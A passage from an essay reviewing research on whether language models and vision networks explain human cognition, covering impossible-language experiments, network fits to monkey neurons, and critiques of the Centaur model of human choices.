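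Their training set-up differed from that of Kallini and colleagues in several ways, including how they divided text into tokens, and they admit that such choices could have changed the results. Still, the failures follow a rough pattern. The real language was harder to learn than a completely reversed version in seven of nine languages, and harder than a version with the first and third words swapped in seven of nine. Reversing a sentence leaves neighbouring words next to each other, and swapping two words leaves most of a long sentence untouched. The real language was easier in eight of nine when the alternative swapped every pair of adjacent words, which disrupts the order throughout. A bias towards closeness, unlike a bias towards human grammar, could explain much of this pattern.

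Larger models seem even less selective. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Makes It Possible* that GPT-2's perplexity was 33 per cent higher on the counting language than on its comparison language. The gap was 13 per cent for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and only 1 per cent for a Qwen model with 14 billion. It did not close for randomly shuffled sentences, which have no order to learn. Jia and colleagues say their findings agree more closely with the linguists' claims than with the results from small models.

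But the Llama and Qwen models had already learned ordinary language before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered text. An English speaker can pick up Pig Latin in an afternoon by learning to convert English into it, but that doesn't show that a baby could acquire it as a first language. The results show that large models adapt easily to unnatural rules, but not that they would learn them equally well from scratch.

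### Whether this disqualifies the models

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald discuss these experiments in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with 25 commentaries. They reject both the view that we can learn nothing about human language from models and the view that models make linguistic theory unnecessary. They argue that models have biases that suit human language, and cite Kallini and colleagues' work as part of their evidence.

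Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, read the same experiments the opposite way. The languages that GPT-2 had serious trouble learning were random, or had a different arbitrary word order for every sentence length. Any learner would find these hard, so GPT-2's difficulty isn't evidence that it has human biases. But the models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, and Bowers and Mitchell argue that each such success falsifies the claim that language models are models of human language. They add that the models need vastly more data than children do, as expected of learners without the right innate biases.

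Futrell and Mahowald object that all the impossible languages in the experiment were harder than English, not just two. That is true, but it doesn't answer the point that some of the differences were small. Their better reply is that people may fail the same test. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Chomsky's supporters can answer that adults may solve such a task as a puzzle, without using whatever children use to acquire language. Ziv and colleagues note that some researchers cite the Italian study as evidence that the brain processes possible and impossible languages in different regions.

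Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, defend the models as instruments rather than theories. Researchers can train a model on an impossible language, which they could not ethically do with a child. Kallini and Potts propose to find out which languages current models learn easily, work out which biases are responsible, and then build models that better distinguish possible from impossible languages. One idea is to weaken a model's memory, since current models in effect remember long passages perfectly and people do not. This approach risks circularity, because if researchers adjust a model until it rejects the languages that linguists call impossible, its agreement with the linguists is no longer evidence. The model would have to predict something further, such as which mistakes children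 make.

Chomsky's two arguments are also in tension. A model that learned impossible languages exactly as easily as English would be a bad theory of why human languages are alike, but an ideal test of the poverty of the stimulus. No hidden preference for human grammar could explain its success with English, so such a model can still show that a child could learn English without innate grammar. If a model instead favoured human-like grammars, a nativist could say that it had something like universal grammar built in.

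### Two mistakes about language models

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (April 2026), Futrell and Mahowald reply to their commentators and trace many of the objections to two mistakes.

Chomsky showed in 1957 that simple statistics about which words follow which cannot explain grammar. His sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although its word combinations almost never occur. Some critics infer that language models cannot represent grammatical structure, because they too learn from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald call this argument the String Statistics Strawman and answer that what a system learns from does not limit what it can represent. Children learn from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. The roles and variables that researchers have found inside trained networks support this reply, though they do not show that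 a model represents grammar as people do.

The other mistake is the As Good As It Gets Assumption, which treats the present limits of research on language models as permanent. Most studies use only English and only text, and many of the best models are too large and too closed to study properly. Futrell and Mahowald regard these as problems to work on rather than reasons to give up. They are right that a limitation of current models is not a limitation in principle. But models that don't exist yet can't serve as evidence, and Piantadosi makes the opposite mistake when he confidently treats improvement in training on small data as inevitable.

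Their position on innateness is more moderate than Piantadosi's. They accept that children may have innate biases, some specific to language, and deny only that these biases must be narrow and absolute. In their view, a learner may have many weak preferences, some useful only for language and others for many tasks, which together make some grammars more likely than others without ruling any out.

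### Which nativist claims survive

Language models most weaken the claim that no general-purpose learner could acquire these rules from examples, however many it had. GPT-5.4 scored above 90 per cent on every part of the test by Yang and colleagues, including questions. The transformer's design also works for images and proteins, so even if it happens to suit language, as a nativist can still argue, any bias it supplies is not specific to grammar. Language models also weaken the view that learners need strict innate limits on which grammars they can consider, because networks learn a great deal of grammar with preferences that don't rule any grammar out.

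Language models have not yet refuted the claim that a child needs innate grammar to learn language from a child's experience. The models that master question formation were trained on far more words than any child could hear, and models trained on a realistic number have not mastered it. To refute the claim, a model would have to learn the rule for questions from about 50 million words or fewer, and apply it to sentences where word-by-word probabilities favour the wrong answer. Nobody has built such a model, though the partial success with islands and reflexives is a reason to think it is possible.

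The experiments also don't show whether children have a universal grammar, since a model could learn the same rules by another route. Evidence on that has to come from children, for example from whether they ever try rules based on word order before settling on the right one. We also don't yet know why human languages avoid rules that count words. If learners do not rule them out, the reason may be how people use languages and pass them on, since a rule that is slightly harder to learn or use could disappear from a language over many generations.

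## Whether networks that predict people explain them

A network can predict what people will do without learning as a child does. Some networks now predict people's choices, and their brains' responses to pictures and sentences, better than the models psychologists built for the purpose. Researchers disagree about how much such a network explains, and have argued about it longest in the study of vision.

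### Fitting a network to a brain

Researchers show a monkey many photographs and record how strongly neurons fire in its inferotemporal cortex, a late stage in the brain's system for recognising objects. They give the same photographs to a network trained to classify images and save the activity of its units. No unit corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researchers use linear regression to find the weighted sum of units that best matches each neuron. For example, a neuron's firing rate might be close to 20 times the activity of one unit plus 5 times the activity of another. If a new photograph produces activities of 0.5 and 0.8 in those units, the formula predicts 20 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.8 = 14 spikes a second. The researchers score the network by how much of the variation in the neurons' responses to new photographs these predictions account for.

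Another method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitting. It measures how differently the network responds to each pair of pictures, does the same for the brain, and correlates the two sets of differences. If the brain responds in nearly the same way to two faces but very differently to a face and a car, a network scores well when its responses show the same pattern.

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in a network trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in the inferotemporal cortex do. Although the network was trained without brain recordings, it matched the neurons better than a network trained directly to predict their responses, as Linsley, Feng and Serre recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025). The result suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the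 brain. It also raised the hope that engineers would produce better models of vision simply by building better image classifiers.

### What a high score can hide

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that a network can score highly at predicting people's responses to photographs without seeing as people do. The photographs differ in shape, colour, texture and background at once, and the score averages over all these differences, so it doesn't show which features produced the match.

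They support this with experiments in which small patches of pixels were added to photographs so that the position of the patch indicated the object's category. The networks learned to classify by the patch. Marin Dujmović and colleagues compared one such network with recordings from monkeys. When categories that the brain represents as similar had patches that were close together, the network resembled the monkeys' brains as closely as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. Its pattern of differences between categories matched the brain's, even though it relied on the patches to tell the categories apart.

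Bowers and his co-authors want researchers to rely instead on controlled experiments, which change one feature at a time. In one of their examples, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People call the result a cat, but a network classified it as an elephant with 63.9 per cent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. Special training can make networks rely more on shape, but they still tend to use local details of an outline rather than its overall form.

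The other example bears more directly on the dispute about structure. Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people to recognise figures made of connected lines, then showed them altered versions. In some, one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. In others, two lines had moved, which changed more of the picture but left every above-or-below relation the same. People often mistook the second kind for the original, but rarely the first. Networks confused both with the original, even after training on such relations. Unlike these networks, people evidently represent how the parts of a figure are arranged, much as they distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John".

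### The replies

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries, and many of the commentators accused Bowers and his co-authors of wanting to abandon deep networks. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny this. They want researchers to keep changing networks' training and design, but to judge the results by controlled experiments.

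A more substantial disagreement was about what a model of vision has to do. Several commentators thought it must at least process photographs. Bradley Love and Robert Mok dismissed much of what laboratory psychology has found as "cognitive science trivia", and James DiCarlo and colleagues complained that the critics offered no better model. Bowers and his co-authors, who include Hummel, answered with examples such as JIM, a network Hummel built with Irving Biederman in 1992. JIM accounts for people's sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts, but it recognises only simple line drawings, so it cannot be compared with other models on tests that use photographs.

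Both sides have a point. A theory of how people recognise objects should apply to real scenes, which JIM can't process, and should also explain why people see a cat in an image that the network classified as an elephant. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) think deep networks can eventually do both, because they have enough capacity to represent the full range of human abilities and researchers can keep extending them. DiCarlo and colleagues announced that Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brains and behaviour, would include a controlled experiment on shape.

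Love and Mok cited an experiment that goes beyond correlation. Nicholas Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of a network with activity recorded from a brain looking at the same picture, after converting it to the network's format. The network still recognised objects more often than chance, which they took as evidence that brains and networks represent objects similarly. But Bowers and his co-authors found in the study's supplementary material that accuracy had fallen from about 80 per cent to less than 10. They add that even a successful substitution could work by converting information about shape in the brain into information about texture in the network, since shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs.

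### Better classifiers, worse models of vision

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agreed with the criticism and added that the mismatch was getting worse as networks grew. In the 2025 study, the best match with inferotemporal neurons on Brain-Score improved as networks became more accurate, until they classified about 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. At that point they accounted for about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The match declined among more accurate networks.

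Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from a standard public collection. Of these networks, 111 (about 30 per cent) were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. Yet EVA-02, a network from 2023 with superhuman accuracy, matched the monkeys' neurons only as well as MobileNetV3, released in 2019.

A possible reason is that the best classifiers use clues that people ignore. In an online game, participants marked the parts of each photograph they thought most useful for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. One network's maps captured about half of the variation in people's maps, but those of more accurate networks matched much less closely because these networks drew on backgrounds, textures and watermarks. Early progress in classification seems to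 have required features that brains also use, while later gains came from other features.

This breaks the link that made the 2014 result promising, because networks can now recognise objects without relying on the features that people use. Something similar may be true of reading. Larger language models are not necessarily better at predicting how long people take to read each word, according to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026).

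However, the design of the networks may not be the obstacle. When Linsley and his colleagues trained networks to classify photographs using the regions that people had marked, the networks also became better at predicting the activity of monkeys' neurons, even though the training included no recordings from monkeys.

Scores for language should be interpreted as carefully as scores for vision. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that transformers predicted nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variation in the brain's responses to written sentences. Variation is explainable if it is consistent enough for a model to predict, and the rest counts as noise. Bowers and colleagues point out that in three of the four data sets, only 4 to 10 per cent of the total variation was explainable. The models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, in some analyses better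 than activity within them.

### A model trained on ten million choices

The networks in these studies had learned to classify pictures or predict text, and any resemblance to people was a side effect. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, Centaur, to predict human behaviour directly. They see it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Griffiths, who proposed assigning symbols and networks to different levels, is a co-author.

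They began by transcribing the records of 160 psychological experiments into English by hand. In these experiments, most of which concern learning and decision-making, 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In one, participants learn which trees grow best in which garden. The transcript gives the instructions, then describes each tree, the key the participant pressed to accept or reject it, and the resulting points.

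Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. Binz and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, so the model was trained to predict what people chose and not the wording of the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

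They then tested Centaur on people and experiments it had not been trained on. For each choice, they recorded −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, and averaged the results. Centaur's average for new participants was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^−0.44, or 64 per cent. Converting the other averages in the same way gives:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' models |
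|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three options, after training on similar tasks with two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions from a law school entrance test | 19% | 15% | No model available |

Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in every experiment but one. The result in the last row is less impressive than the others, because questions on that entrance test normally have five possible answers, and if the experiment kept all five, guessing would get 20 per cent of them right.

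The comparison with psychologists' models was also somewhat uneven. Researchers usually adjust these models to each participant, for example by estimating how quickly that person learns. Binz and colleagues used the same settings for everybody, because they were predicting people whose data had not been used to fit the models. But Centaur reads all of a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so it can adapt to that person's habits.

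### Superhuman memory and missing instructions

Bowers and other critics tested Centaur soon after its release. In a test of short-term memory, it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven, according to a report in the journal *Science* quoted in *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). *Science* (2025) reported that the critics also found Centaur's reaction times to be superhuman.

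Fodor and Pylyshyn could set such limits aside because they were defending a theory of competence, but Binz and colleagues cannot, because they offer Centaur as a model of what people actually do. On reaction times, though, the two sides are measuring different things. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how quickly people would respond, and did not ask Centaur itself to respond at human speed. They relied on Hick's law, according to which people respond more slowly the more uncertain they are. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77 per cent for one based on the psychologists' models.

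Other critics, Xie and Zhu, found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over the psychologists' models came from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur could beat those models even without a description of the task, and it did worse than them on some tasks when it had no record of earlier choices.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reports a more drastic test. Liu and Ding took the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and altered the text in three ways. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. With the instructions removed or replaced, Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. With only the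 key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The result with the false instruction is less damaging than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict participants, and the transcript still showed a participant pressing various keys in response to what happened. A psychologist who had to guess the next key would also ignore an instruction that the participant was plainly not following. The result with key presses alone is harder to answer. A model given no information about the task can succeed only by using regularities such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses. These are real facts about people, but the experiments were not designed to study them. But Centaur predicted people significantly better with the full text than with any of the altered versions, so it also uses information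 about the task.

### Predicting the next choice and making all of them

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person over a whole experiment. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, and these rates swap halfway through. The person chooses the first machine until a while after the swap, then changes to the second for good. A model that always predicts the person will repeat their last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. But when the model makes its own choices, it never leaves the machine it started with.

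When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur make every choice itself in a task like this, it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less accurately but adapted more as it should. This part of the study is weaker evidence because they compared the networks with a simple learning model rather than with people.

The next task did use human data. People chose between two options, with either one or six free choices ahead of them. With six, they are more willing to try an option they know little about, because they can use what they learn. Centaur did not show this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur did about as well as people on the same task, with an average score of 54.12 against 52.78 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, and a model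 can match people's average score without exploring more when it has more choices left.

Centaur did worst on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not part of its training. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, which changes without warning. Centaur kept following old rules, and lost track of correct ones, far more often than people do. Namazova and colleagues still call Centaur a significant step towards predicting human behaviour, but not yet a reliable substitute for human participants or an accurate model of cognition.

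### Whether a predictor can be a theory

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that even a model that passed all these tests might explain nothing. In their view, a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, such as a way of storing memories or choosing actions, and Centaur proposes none. A theory should also rule out some kinds of behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict that if the data showed it. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

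The complaint that such a model could fit anything applies more to the method of building Centaur than to the trained model, which makes definite predictions. Some of them failed in the card-sorting test, but nobody can learn much from the failure. If a psychologist proposes that people hold about seven items in memory, and people turn out to hold four, the psychologist knows which assumption to change. Centaur's 70 billion weights contain no stated assumption about memory, so a wrong prediction doesn't show researchers which assumption to change.

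*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the case for Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's main tasks, but did not train them on people's choices. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and such models could also match its fit to brain recordings. Da Pelo and colleagues consider it a fallacy to infer a shared mechanism from this kind of fit, which is essentially the inference from success to truth that van Rooij and Guest criticise.

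Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, had not answered Live Science's questions about the Zhejiang study when the site published its report (Hughes, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). But in their original article, they argue that a predictor can help to produce explanations, and they give an example. Participants saw four experts' ratings of two products and chose one of the products. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what the participants were doing. It suggested that they chose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert.

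This rule predicted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much less well than Centaur. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. Counting ratings gives A 1 point and B 2. Weighting the experts at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 gives A 1 point and B 0.375. If both methods matter equally, A averages 1 and B about 1.19, so people should be almost evenly divided, whereas the strict rule clearly favours B.

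The revised rule fitted the data as well as Centaur, and anyone can understand it. Centaur showed how much there was to explain and where the existing rule went wrong, but it did not supply the explanation. A predictor can be useful in this way even if it works nothing like a person, though this is a more modest use than the talk of a unified theory suggests. Marcel Binz himself told BBC Science Focus that he hoped such models would teach us something about the mind "later on". The neuroscientist Katherine Storrs similarly said in Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* that the Centaur article made some unjustified claims but that the work might eventually pay off.

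### When a match counts as explanation

Shah and colleagues set out four stages that a comparison between a model and people should pass through before anyone treats the model as an explanation. Their example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle used in intelligence tests, in which people work out which shape is missing from a patterned grid.

In the first stage, researchers *adapt the task* so that the model can do it. Taylor Webb and colleagues turned each shape into digits for features such as type, size and colour. A row of small, medium and large circles might become "1 1", "1 2" and "1 3", where the first digit stands for the type of shape and the second for its size. If the next row starts with "2 1" and "2 2", the missing item is "2 3". This keeps the relations between the shapes but spares the model part of the task, because someone looking at the picture has to notice that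 size matters. A fair comparison would give people the digits too. Orr and colleagues complain that nobody has given people the written versions of the experiments that Centaur was given.

The second stage is to *choose a linking hypothesis*, which states what in the model corresponds to what in people. Researchers can ask the model for the answer and compare it with people's answers. They can check whether the right answer has a lower surprisal than the wrong ones. They can look in the model's internal activity for the relations that define the puzzle, or treat the length of its written reasoning as the counterpart of the time people take. Each link has a weakness. For instance, rewording a question can change the model's answer, and its written reasoning may misrepresent how it reached its conclusion.

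The choice matters because different links can give opposite results. For example, a model might solve easy and hard puzzles equally often but write more before answering the hard ones. Its accuracy would be unlike that of people, who make more mistakes on hard puzzles, but its longer reasoning would match the extra time they take. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend using several links and checking whether they agree.

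Next, researchers *compare the model's results with people's*, paying most attention to the conditions that distinguish one theory from another. People and a model might both solve 80 per cent of the puzzles overall. But if people's scores fall from 95 to 65 per cent as the puzzles involve more rules, while the model's stay at 80, the equal averages hide an important difference. Bowers and his colleagues criticise Brain-Score for hiding such differences, because it has combined the results of carefully controlled conditions into a single number.

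A model that passes these three stages shows that a system of its kind can produce the human pattern. To find out why it does, researchers have to *compare different models, or altered versions of one model*. Later studies of the digit puzzles varied the models, the format of the problems and the wording of the questions. Researchers could also switch off the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B. If the model then failed mainly on puzzles with several rules, those heads would help explain its success on them. Psychologists could then test the hypothesis that people also label items by their role in a pattern, by looking for errors in which someone applies the right rule to the wrong item.

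Centaur has gone through the first three stages on an unusually large scale but has made little progress on the fourth. Comparing it with Llama shows, as expected, that training on human choices improves predictions of human choices, but does not identify what in the trained model is responsible. Linsley and his co-workers ran a much smaller experiment that explains more. They trained networks on the regions people had marked in photographs, which changed what the networks relied on and improved their match with monkeys' neurons. Part of the earlier mismatch therefore came from relying on the wrong parts of the picture.
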